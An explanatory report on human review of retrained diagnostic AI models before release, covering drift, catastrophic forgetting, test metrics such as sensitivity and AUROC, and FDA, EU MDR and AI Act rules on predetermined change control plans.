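# Human review before updates to learning diagnostic AI: safeguards, failures and regulatory requirements

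## How a diagnostic AI service learns, and where a person checks the update

Diagnostic AI is software that uses X-ray images or other patient data to estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised about 1,450 devices containing AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Some diagnostic AI runs as a cloud service. Hospitals send images to the maker's servers and receive results, so the maker can change the software for every customer at once.

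A diagnostic AI service uses a model, which turns an image into a score using a very large set of numbers called weights. The maker trains the model by running it on images with known diagnoses and adjusting the weights until the scores fit those diagnoses. Patients, scanners and clinical habits change over the years, so the maker may retrain the model on newer cases. The retrained model may be better than the old one, worse, or better for some patients and worse for others. Human review before an update means that a person checks which of these is true and decides whether the new version may replace the old one before it reaches patients.

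### One update from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a service flags chest radiographs that may show pneumonia. Sixty hospitals together send it 6,000 images a day. The maker keeps the images that contracts and privacy law allow, and someone decides which hospitals and months the new training set will cover.

Each image then needs a reference diagnosis, which the maker will use to score the model. Radiologists can supply it by reading the image again, which is slow. Software can instead extract it from the written report, as it did for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large public collections of chest radiographs. But ambiguous wording in reports makes labels such as "No Finding" inconsistent, according to *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group that the UK medicines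 and devices regulator convened. A person can check for inconsistent labels by comparing a sample of them with the images.

Next the maker divides the cases. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) distinguishes training, tuning and test data. Training data set the model's weights, and tuning data help the maker choose among a few trained versions. The maker keeps test data out of training and uses them to estimate the model's performance. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training and tuning data. Engineers often call the tuning set the "validation" set, a usage the FDA avoids, so anyone reading a maker's "validation results" needs to check which set produced them.

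The maker can retrain the model from scratch on old and new cases together, or fine-tune it, which means continuing from the current weights with the new cases. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that retraining from scratch is often impossible, because data protection rules have made some of the old images unavailable or because the computation costs too much. Either method produces a candidate model, a retrained version that has not yet been used on patients.

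The maker runs the candidate on the test data and compares the results with those of the model in use and with acceptance criteria, which are thresholds fixed before the test. A named person then approves or rejects the candidate at the review gate. People may have looked at the data, the labels and the test plan earlier, but at this step one person's refusal keeps the candidate out of all sixty hospitals. After approval, the servers load the new version and all the hospitals start receiving its results. Staff watch for signs of decline (drift detection) and can go back to the earlier version if they find any.

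### What the reviewer's numbers mean

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 radiographs, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the service flags every image whose score passes a fixed threshold. For the model in use, the counts are these:

| | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 |
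| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. If the model flags 90 of 100 sick patients and doesn't flag 810 of 900 healthy ones, both are 90%. Lower sensitivity means more missed diagnoses, while lower specificity means more false alarms, which lead to needless tests, anxiety and sometimes treatment.

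A candidate model might flag 85 of the sick patients and 63 of the healthy ones. It would classify 922 images correctly, compared with the old model's 900, so a test report that gave only overall accuracy would show an improvement. But it would also miss five more sick patients per thousand images. At 6,000 images a day with the same mix of patients, that is 30 more missed cases a day across the service. The five is a net figure, so the candidate may have missed twelve cases that the old model caught (called negative flips) and caught seven that the old model missed.

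The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1.0 is perfect. The test set above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the sick patient has the higher score in 76,500 of them, counting each tie as half.

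AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If retraining cut every score by a tenth, neither the order nor the AUROC would change, but an unchanged threshold would flag fewer patients, and some of those missed would be sick. Checking calibration, the agreement between scores and actual frequencies, would reveal the change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) explains that in a well-calibrated model, 80% of patients given a score of 0.8 have the disease. It cites a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which calibration decayed while the ranking of patients held steady, so a reviewer who saw only AUROC would have missed the decline.

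### From locked models to continuous learning

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a locked model as one that gives the same result every time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Makers can still update locked models. In a 2019 statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA eyes new framework for AI that continuously learns*, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said that makers usually train their locked algorithms on new data at intervals, then verify and validate them by hand. At the other end of the range is continuous learning, in which software puts changes to the model into use with no human step.

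Most designs proposed for clinics fall between locked models and fully automatic updating. The FDA treats a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) proposes more regular updates in batches, each a distinct version with its own test record. It judges fully continuous ("online") learning impractical for now because it makes versions hard to track and behaviour hard to keep consistent. *ReclAIm* (2025) describes a more automated research system made up of AI agents. A user types a request to compare a heart-enlargement model's current results on X-rays with its results from development, and the agents fine-tune the model if they find a significant drop.

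The 2019 discussion paper also divides adaptation into two stages, which may be its most useful idea for human review. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns how to change, for instance from cases added to its training set. In the updating stage, the new version goes into use. Because human review takes place between the stages, a maker could let software retrain the pneumonia model every night and still release nothing until a person had approved it.

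The FDA's later guidance distinguishes automatic changes, which software implements by itself, from manual changes, which involve steps that require "human input, action, review, and/or decision-making". That wording is wide enough to cover both three radiologists who spend two weeks re-reading every case on which the old and new models disagree and an engineer who sees a green tick and presses a button. On a literal reading, even the typed request in *ReclAIm* might count as human input if a hospital set the fine-tuned model to go straight into use, though nobody would have looked at the result. A maker's statement that it updates "manually" therefore establishes that a person took part somewhere, but not what that person saw, how long they had or whether they could refuse.

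Automatic updates also involve human judgement, but earlier, when people decide what the software may change. The FDA suggests that makers limit the range of automatic updates. It also wants the choice between automatic and manual updates stated in the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan of future changes that the regulator authorises along with the device.

### When the world changes and the model does not

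A locked model can get worse without anyone touching it. Write X for the image and y for the correct diagnosis. Rotalinti and colleagues sort the causes by which probability has moved:

- Covariate drift is a change in P(X), the mix of images that the model receives. New scanners cause it, and so do new groups of patients.
- Target drift is a change in P(y), how common each diagnosis is. Pneumonia rates in the COVID-19 pandemic are an example.
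- Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the diagnosis that goes with a given image. A revised diagnostic guideline can cause it overnight.

The review describes a case of covariate drift in which a software update to mammography machines slightly altered the images they produced. An AI system for breast screening then began recalling three times as many women, although the AI itself had not changed. Adjusting its decision threshold for the new scanner software fixed the problem without retraining. The three causes are hard to tell apart because each can produce the same fall in performance and several often act together.

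Hellmeier and colleagues make a more practical distinction between shift from one hospital to another and shift over time within one hospital. Their example is a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patient records. Its accuracy varied widely between hospitals from the start. Then COVID-19 changed the patient population, and at least one large academic hospital switched the model off.

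### When retraining does the damage

Retraining is the obvious answer to drift, but it can make a model worse at cases it used to handle well. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the cases used for retraining, and unless the maker takes precautions, nothing in the procedure protects performance on cases missing from that data. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. Guan and colleagues warn that it can affect rare conditions and particular groups of patients, where a small test set is least likely to show it.

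Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, measured how fine-tuning at a new site affected models that detect pneumothorax, air trapped around a collapsed lung. They trained models on chest radiographs from three US institutions (the National Institutes of Health, or NIH; Stanford; and Beth Israel in Boston), then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 images from another of the three. In all six pairings, AUROC rose at the new site, by 0.075 on average, and fell at the original site, by 0.176 on average. The NIH model's AUROC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 on Beth Israel's images and fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on the NIH's.

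These losses are probably near the worst a competent maker would see, because the fine-tuning changed every weight and used only images from the new site. Mixing in old cases helps if the maker still has them, and so does changing less of the model. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) froze the main network and added a small module for each new dataset. After learning CheXpert, their model lost only 0.012 AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, where two established methods lost about 6 and 11 times as much. The software must also choose the right module for each image, which it did for 75% of them. The experiment tested one sequence of two datasets with one random seed, so the small loss is encouraging but limited evidence.

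An update can also appear to help when it doesn't. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined updates that a simple rule would accept because their validation score had gone up. Across five collections of datasets, between 12.5% and 25.6% of these updates were no better than the old model, or were worse, when tested on held-out data. In the collection of 12 clinical tasks, the share was 20%. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share ranged from 38% to 64%. The study covered many kinds of change, including new thresholds and combinations of models, so these are not failure rates for retraining on new patients. The cause still applies to retraining, though. Anyone who picks the best of many versions using one set of data, and then judges it on the same data, will overrate it.

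### The cost of leaving the model alone

Rejecting every update to avoid these dangers is also risky, because the old model keeps getting more out of date and a rejected candidate might have fixed it. González and colleagues argue that obsolete models were routinely left in use too long because, until recently, a retrained model needed fresh approval in the United States and the European Union, and the process was slow and expensive.

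Records show that retraining has been rare. Among 416 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by mid-2023, Wu and colleagues found reported updates for 101 and reported retraining on new data for only six. The true number may be higher, since the reports for another 22 didn't specify what kind of change was made to the model. PCCPs are meant to make retraining easier, but *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one.

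Sometimes neither approving nor rejecting an update is a good option. Fine-tuning one pneumothorax model raises its AUROC at Beth Israel from 0.645 to 0.883 but lowers it at the NIH from 0.835 to 0.691. A reviewer who had to choose one version for both sites would have to accept a low AUROC at one of them.

The solution is to allow more than one model. The FDA distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ by site or even by patient. Hellmeier and colleagues favour local changes and propose starting with one certified base model, testing it on each hospital's past cases, fine-tuning it there if it falls short, and repeating the process. The maker has to do the fine-tuning because a hospital can stop using a device but lacks the technical access to alter it. Local updates also confine a bad release to one hospital. For the invented pneumonia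 service, however, they would create as many as sixty candidates instead of one, each needing its own test cases and decision. A small hospital may also see too few cases of a rare disease in a year to test its candidate.

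## What US regulators require before a changed model is released

In the United States, the maker decides first whether an update needs the FDA's permission. It must document the change either way, and the FDA may later disagree with its decision, but the agency sees an update before release only if the maker submits it.

What a submission involves depends on how the device reached the market. The Congressional Research Service describes three routes:

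- In a 510(k) notification, the maker of a moderate-risk device shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Most AI devices took this route.
- In a De Novo request, the maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device asks the FDA to classify it.
- In a premarket approval (PMA) application, the maker of a high-risk device supplies clinical evidence to support it.

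In 2024, the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices through the 510(k) route and 372 days through De Novo, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). At either pace, a maker that retrained its pneumonia model every three months and submitted every version would have the next version ready before the FDA decided on the previous one.

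### Three questions in order

A maker with a candidate ready for release has to settle up to three questions:

1. Could the change significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness? If not, the maker records it and may release it.
2. If it could, does an authorised PCCP list the change? If not, the maker needs a new submission.
3. If a plan does list it, did the maker use the plan's methods and meet its performance requirements? If so, the maker records the change and may release it. If not, it will probably need a new submission.

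The test for whether a change needs a new submission is stricter for high-risk devices, which require premarket approval (PMA), than for devices cleared through the 510(k) process. A 510(k) device needs a new submission when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to its intended use. A PMA device needs a supplement, a further application to the FDA, for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

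An improvement can count as a significant effect. The FDA lists better performance from retraining on new data among the changes that may suit a PCCP, and it reserves PCCPs for changes that would otherwise generally need a new submission. The maker of the pneumonia service should therefore expect routine retraining to need either a PCCP or a new submission. Moving a button on the results screen probably wouldn't need either.

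The FDA's published flowchart for devices that already have a plan uses a different order, in which the maker checks the plan first and turns to the significance test only if the change is outside the plan or the maker didn't follow it. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, an official explains that a change outside the plan may still need no submission. The order doesn't affect whether a submission is needed, but it does affect the paperwork, because a maker that departs from its plan has to justify any claim that the departure was insignificant. The FDA strongly encourages makers in that position to talk to its reviewers first.

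### What section 515C changed

Congress wrote PCCPs into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a plan and a change is consistent with it, the maker doesn't need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement. The section covers every type of device, with or without AI. Plans are optional, and a maker can still submit each change separately.

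The section also requires a planned change to keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA can require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. According to FDA slides, the device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes. A maker therefore shouldn't be able to get a weak model authorised by promising to retrain it later.

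Another provision concerns predicates, the existing devices to which companies compare new ones to show equivalence. Suppose a company wants to show that its new device is equivalent to the pneumonia service, which has been updated four times under its plan. The company must compare its device with the version that the FDA originally authorised. Without this rule, new products could be judged against a model that no regulator had examined. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

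Section 515C's most important effect on human review is to change who examines the test results. FDA staff examine them for each significant change before release unless the maker has a plan, in which case the staff examine the plan in advance and the maker examines the results. The FDA expects the maker to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but to keep it on file. If the maker later files a new submission, it should summarise the changes made under the plan, though the FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether they were adequate. Under a plan, the maker's review gate may therefore be the only point at which anyone examines an update's results before the model reaches patients.

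### Which guidance is current

The FDA's current guidance on PCCPs was issued in August 2025 and replaced the December 2024 version. The FDA's summary of the current guidance describes the same three-part plan and routes to market as the December version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the December version did. The December version was already final, although Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) calls it "initial guidance".

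The December 2024 text's references to quality-system rules may be out of date, because a new regulation replaced most of those rules with an international standard, ISO 13485, on February 2, 2026. Since the reissue, the FDA has also added a page on PCCPs and a set of hypothetical examples for novel devices, both dated October 20, 2026, in *CDRH New* (2026), its running list of device announcements.

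FDA guidance does not bind a maker. "Should" in the guidance means a recommendation, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan, however, the maker must follow it for every update released under that plan. If the plan says three radiologists will read every test image, three must do so, even though no regulation requires that number.

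### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of the pneumonia service wants to retrain its model twice a year on new radiographs from the same kinds of patients and scanners. The maker aims to raise sensitivity from 90% to at least 92% while keeping specificity at 88% or above. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends that the maker describe this plan in three linked documents.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the algorithm over time" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it expects to update, whether people or software will put the changes into use, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If versions will differ, the maker explains which local conditions justify the difference.

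Three kinds of change may be suitable for a plan: improvements in measured performance, new sources of input (such as another make of scanner), and use in a particular group of patients within the population already covered. The FDA generally expects the device to keep its indications for use, meaning the condition and patients it is for. Even a suitable type of change may be too risky for a particular device, and some changes may not be suitable for any plan.

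The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria. The FDA suggests a table that matches every planned change to its methods, which makes omissions easy to spot. If the pneumonia plan listed "add portable X-ray machines" but gave no test on images from them, the table would have an empty cell.

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change, considers the benefits and the risks, including possible harm and bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol would control those risks. The FDA also asks how each change would affect the others and what all of them would do together. Retraining the model and adding support for a new scanner might each be safe alone, but a model retrained mostly on images from the new scanner could get worse on images from the old ones.

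The FDA expects that most alterations to an authorised plan will need a new submission, because a looser test or a wider list of changes could affect safety. The plan is tied to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it. If the maker significantly changes the device in a way the plan doesn't cover, it has to submit the changed device and establish the plan again.

### What the protocol has to cover

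The FDA divides the modification protocol into four components, and it wants all four addressed for every planned change.

Data management covers where new cases will come from, which patients the maker will include, and how it will decide the correct diagnosis for each image. If clinicians supply the diagnosis, the protocol should specify how many there will be, what qualifications they will have, what information they will see and how they will settle disagreements. It should also explain how the maker will keep a sequestered test set, which the FDA defines as one that the maker cannot access for model development. A maker that wants to use the same test set for several updates needs a way to stop its developers from learning too much about it from repeated results.

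Retraining practices cover what may change inside the model and what must stay fixed. The maker identifies the processing steps that retraining will alter, justifies any change to the model's architecture and names the trigger for retraining, which could be a date, a certain number of new cases or a measured drift in the data. For the pneumonia service, a trigger of "every six months" would be easy to audit, but "when performance declines" would be easy to audit only if the plan also specified the performance measure, the hospitals and the size of the decline.

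Performance evaluation covers the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker should test both the features it meant to change and those it didn't, and compare the changed model with the previous version and the original. The FDA's suggested questions include how the maker will prevent a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, from causing an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. The FDA also asks which high-risk groups of patients need separate results and which difficult cases the test will include.

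The exact wording of a criterion can decide whether a candidate passes. Suppose a plan requires 90% sensitivity, and a candidate flags 94 of 100 sick patients. Its measured sensitivity is 94%, but the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of patients, runs from about 88% to 97%. The candidate passes if the criterion applies to the measured value and fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. If it flagged 376 of 400 sick patients, the measured value would be the same, but the interval would run from about 91% to 96% and the candidate would pass either way. A plan that doesn't specify which value the criterion applies to is faulty, and the reviewer should not choose one after seeing the result.

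Update procedures describe how the maker will install the new version, what it will tell users and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose that the device has a PCCP and, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It also suggests that makers consider whether hospitals can decline the update, whether there is a plan for rollback, and whether they will rerun old images through the new model, if they can, and tell anyone whose result would have changed in a clinically meaningful way. Because these are only points to consider, an authorised plan may not give hospitals the right to refuse an update or guarantee that it can be reversed.

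### When a candidate fails or the maker departs from the plan

The FDA recommends that every protocol state that if a candidate misses its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record it and not release the change. Under such a plan, the reviewer cannot approve a candidate that narrowly missed a criterion, however good its other results look.

The one exception is that the maker may test again if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the specific contents of the plan. A batch of corrupted image files would seem to qualify. A conclusion that the test patients were "unusually difficult" should not, because the plan itself says how to choose them. Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A poor candidate with a 5% chance of passing one test has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.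 A reviewer should therefore see the results of every attempt and the reason for each repeat.

According to the December 2024 text, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". These legal categories can apply even if nobody has tampered with the device or printed a false label. Federal law prohibits companies from putting such devices into interstate commerce, and the FDA can respond with measures including seizure and injunction. A departure can begin well before release, for instance if the maker collects data in a way the plan doesn't allow.

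Holding back an update carries no such risk. The FDA does not treat it as a departure from the plan when a maker chooses not to make a planned change, or submits the change for ordinary review instead. A reviewer under commercial pressure to approve a doubtful candidate can point to this, and can add that releasing a model that failed its criteria could put an unlawful device into sixty hospitals.

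### One change that passes and two that need a submission

One of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance analyses chest radiographs from hospital patients with feeding tubes, and moves images that may show a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. Its authorised plan allows the maker to retrain the model to raise sensitivity from one stated level to another, and to make the device work with more X-ray machines.

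In the first scenario, the maker retrains and retests the model as the protocol describes. Sensitivity reaches the target, and performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. The maker updates the labelling as planned. Although the change could significantly affect effectiveness, the plan lists it and the maker followed the plan. Under the three questions above, the maker can therefore document the change and release the new version without a submission.

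In the second scenario, the maker uses the same collection of images to train the model to find pneumothorax as well. The new function is as sensitive and specific as the one for feeding tubes, but the FDA still requires a new submission because the plan did not mention pneumothorax. The FDA had never considered which pneumothorax patients belonged in the test, what performance would be good enough, or what would happen to patients whose pneumothorax the software missed.

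In another of the FDA's examples, a maker fails on the third question. Its device recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The maker carries out that retraining but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. It therefore needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change. The same would apply to the pneumonia service if its plan promised diagnoses from three radiologists and the maker could find only two. Changing the reference standard can raise or lower measured sensitivity even if the model stays the same.

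Makers have also used plans for real diagnostic software. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity requirements as the original device.

### Automatic updates

The FDA will consider plans for continuous learning that include automatic updates, though it describes these devices as more complex. Its decision will depend on the benefits and risks of the device, the particular changes, and its own experience with such plans. It suggests limits on the range of automatic updates and recommends that makers discuss them early through its Q-Submission programme, which gives feedback before a formal application but doesn't authorise anything.

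The FDA doesn't specify what the boundaries should be. For the pneumonia service, a maker might let software adjust the decision threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 but not alter the model's weights. Such a limit would be easy to enforce, and the maker could test both extremes in advance. A useful boundary on nightly retraining would be much harder to set, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on some patients.

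In all six of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker tests the change before releasing it, so none shows what an acceptable plan for automatic updates would look like. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, cautions that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

Most makers must have a person approve each update, because the rules on quality systems require them to review and approve design changes. Section 515C does not itself impose this requirement, and a PCCP can specify excellent tests without specifying who reads the results.

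### How many devices have a plan

The count of 43 plans among 794 AI devices, or 5.4%, comes from Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*. They also checked which parts of each plan the public could see. Eglovitch gives the results:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans that reported it publicly |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
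| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

An element missing from a plan's public description may still be in the plan, since the FDA may have seen details that the maker kept confidential, but a hospital could not read about it. Among plans that described how the maker would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to labelling or instructions, and only 33% mentioned a notice in the software. A radiologist is more likely to see a notice on the screen than a revised instruction manual.

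Other researchers have reached different totals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The 28 from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 already add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues counted for 2023 to 2025, so either the studies counted different things or at least one miscounted. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the preprint's researchers found that the FDA's database disagreed with the device's own summary, and they had to resolve the discrepancies by hand.

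The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but in every count only a small minority of devices have plans. More recently, the consultancy Innolitics reported in *April 2026* (2026) that 3 of the 27 AI devices authorised that month had them. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some makers may not intend to retrain their models, and others may prefer to submit changes one at a time rather than commit to tests years in advance.

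The radiology preprint also scored how fully public documents described each plan, using eight points drawn from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries gave continuous monitoring measures or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA asks for retraining triggers in the protocol, but its list of what to publish covers only planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how users will be told. A maker could publish everything on that list and still leave a hospital unable to tell whether an update was overdue. To judge the maker's review, an outsider would have to ask for the protocol.

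### Why the FDA kept its own review for radiology AI

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease and software that moves urgent images up the queue. Makers would have assessed the risks themselves and drawn up plans to monitor their devices after release. The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, after receiving more than 45 public comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Most of the comments opposed the petition, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

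The petition for exemption from premarket review argued that users, as trained radiologists, would readily notice changes that affected safety or effectiveness. The FDA disagreed, because radiologists often don't know the patient's true condition when they read the image. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist may need a biopsy to learn whether the software flagged a real cancer. A radiologist who sees one image at a time would find it even harder to notice that an update had lowered sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Although the FDA was discussing exemption, its argument is also a reason to check updates before release rather than rely on users to notice problems.

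The FDA also doubted that a maker's past success shows it can test its next product well. It reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of them on hold at some stage, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from makers that already had an authorised device of this kind. The holds suggest that outside reviewers often find faults in test evidence that a maker considered ready, although a hold shows only that the FDA wanted something corrected, not that the device would have harmed patients.

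That finding is in some tension with the FDA's suggestion that makers use PCCPs for some of what the petition wanted. FDA staff can correct a poor test design before they authorise a plan, but they won't review how well each later update was tested or what the results were. The FDA would trust makers less broadly than the petition proposed, because a plan covers only listed changes and agreed methods, but the maker still checks its own work within those limits.

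The April refusal may not be final. On September 16, 2026, the FDA listed another Federal Register notice on exempting the same types of radiology device, which makers should check before relying on the refusal.

### Generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, raises further problems for advance approval of changes. The maker of a model that gives a pneumonia score can measure its sensitivity and compare it with a threshold. If a model writes a full radiology report, the maker must also decide how to count invented findings, missing findings and misleading sentences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

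On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. The paper sets no requirements, so section 515C and the August 2025 guidance still apply to any maker that wants a PCCP.

Before the paper appeared, some people already wanted an entirely new framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under it, regulators would treat generative AI more like a health professional than a device, or share the work with other agencies. On AI devices in general, some argued that the FDA needs new legal powers, especially to monitor performance after release, while others thought its existing powers were flexible enough. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs changes in the law to oversee the performance of AI devices in use.

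## What the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries require

When a maker sells its pneumonia service in the European Union as well as the United States, a notified body assesses the maker and certifies its devices. A notified body is usually a private company that a national government has designated, and the maker chooses which one to use and pays its fees. No EU agency authorises diagnostic AI before sale. Planned changes also have a weaker legal basis than in the United States, because neither EU nor British device law yet has a provision in force like section 515C.

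### Changes to a certified device in the EU

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes by risk. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. Every device in these classes needs a certificate from a notified body.

For class III devices and some implants, the maker needs approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. The maker tells the notified body what it plans to change, and the notified body decides whether to supplement the existing certificate or require a new conformity assessment, the full procedure for certifying a device. The rule omits the word "significantly", so it is closer to the FDA's test for high-risk devices than to its test for 510(k) devices.

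Most class IIa and IIb devices come under a looser rule. The notified body certifies the maker's quality system and examines the technical files for a sample of its devices. The maker must report any substantial change it plans to that system or to the range of devices it covers, and the notified body assesses the change. Whether a retrained model needs approval depends largely on the notified body's own procedures and its contract with the maker. Two makers could therefore face different requirements for retraining similar models in the same way.

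Baker McKenzie's *AI as a Medical Device* (2023) notes that a maker that often retrains its model has to report "substantial" and "significant" changes, but can't be certain in advance which retraining will count. A careful maker would get its notified body's view in writing before the first update, and anyone judging a past review should ask to see that correspondence.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

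The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The pneumonia service meets both conditions. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, the maker won't need a separate AI Act procedure, because the notified body will check the Act's requirements during the device assessment.

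Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with its requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes are not substantial modifications if the maker fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

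A locked model that its maker retrains twice a year may not "continue to learn" in this sense, because the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, describe such learning as automatic adaptation. The maker can instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. Either way, the plan has to be part of that assessment, so a maker can't use a plan drawn up after certification to excuse an update.

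Article 43(4) does not require a person to approve each planned change. As with an American PCCP, outsiders examine the plan once and the maker then carries it out. The Act also allows continuous learning if the maker has documented how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

This would help little if the same update still needed approval under the MDR. In June 2025 the EU's coordinating bodies for device regulation and for the AI Act issued joint guidance on how the two laws interact, which the European Commission announced as *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, changes that the maker predetermined and the notified body assessed at the start are not substantial modifications under the AI Act, and should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. This reading of the MDR gives makers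 something close to a PCCP without changing device law. But the guidance isn't binding, and this part of it concerns systems that are high-risk under rules that don't yet apply to devices. A notified body might accept the argument today but doesn't have to.

Unplanned changes need two separate checks because, as OpenRegulatory points out, a "substantial modification" under the AI Act does not automatically match a significant change under the MDR. Suppose a maker retrains its model on images from only four of the sixty hospitals and measured performance stays the same. A notified body might find no significant change under the MDR, but the narrower training data could breach the AI Act's rules on representative data.

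Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later receives. If radiologists see the AI's flags while writing their reports, and the maker takes its training labels from those reports, the model may learn its own mistakes. Makers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. Article 10 separately requires makers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs, so the maker of a locked model would gain little by arguing that Article 15's duty doesn't cover it.

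### Whether Article 14 covers the approval of updates

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This wording points to oversight during use rather than a review gate before release. The maker must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system appoints these people. For the pneumonia service, they would be hospital staff, who see results from a model that the maker has already released.

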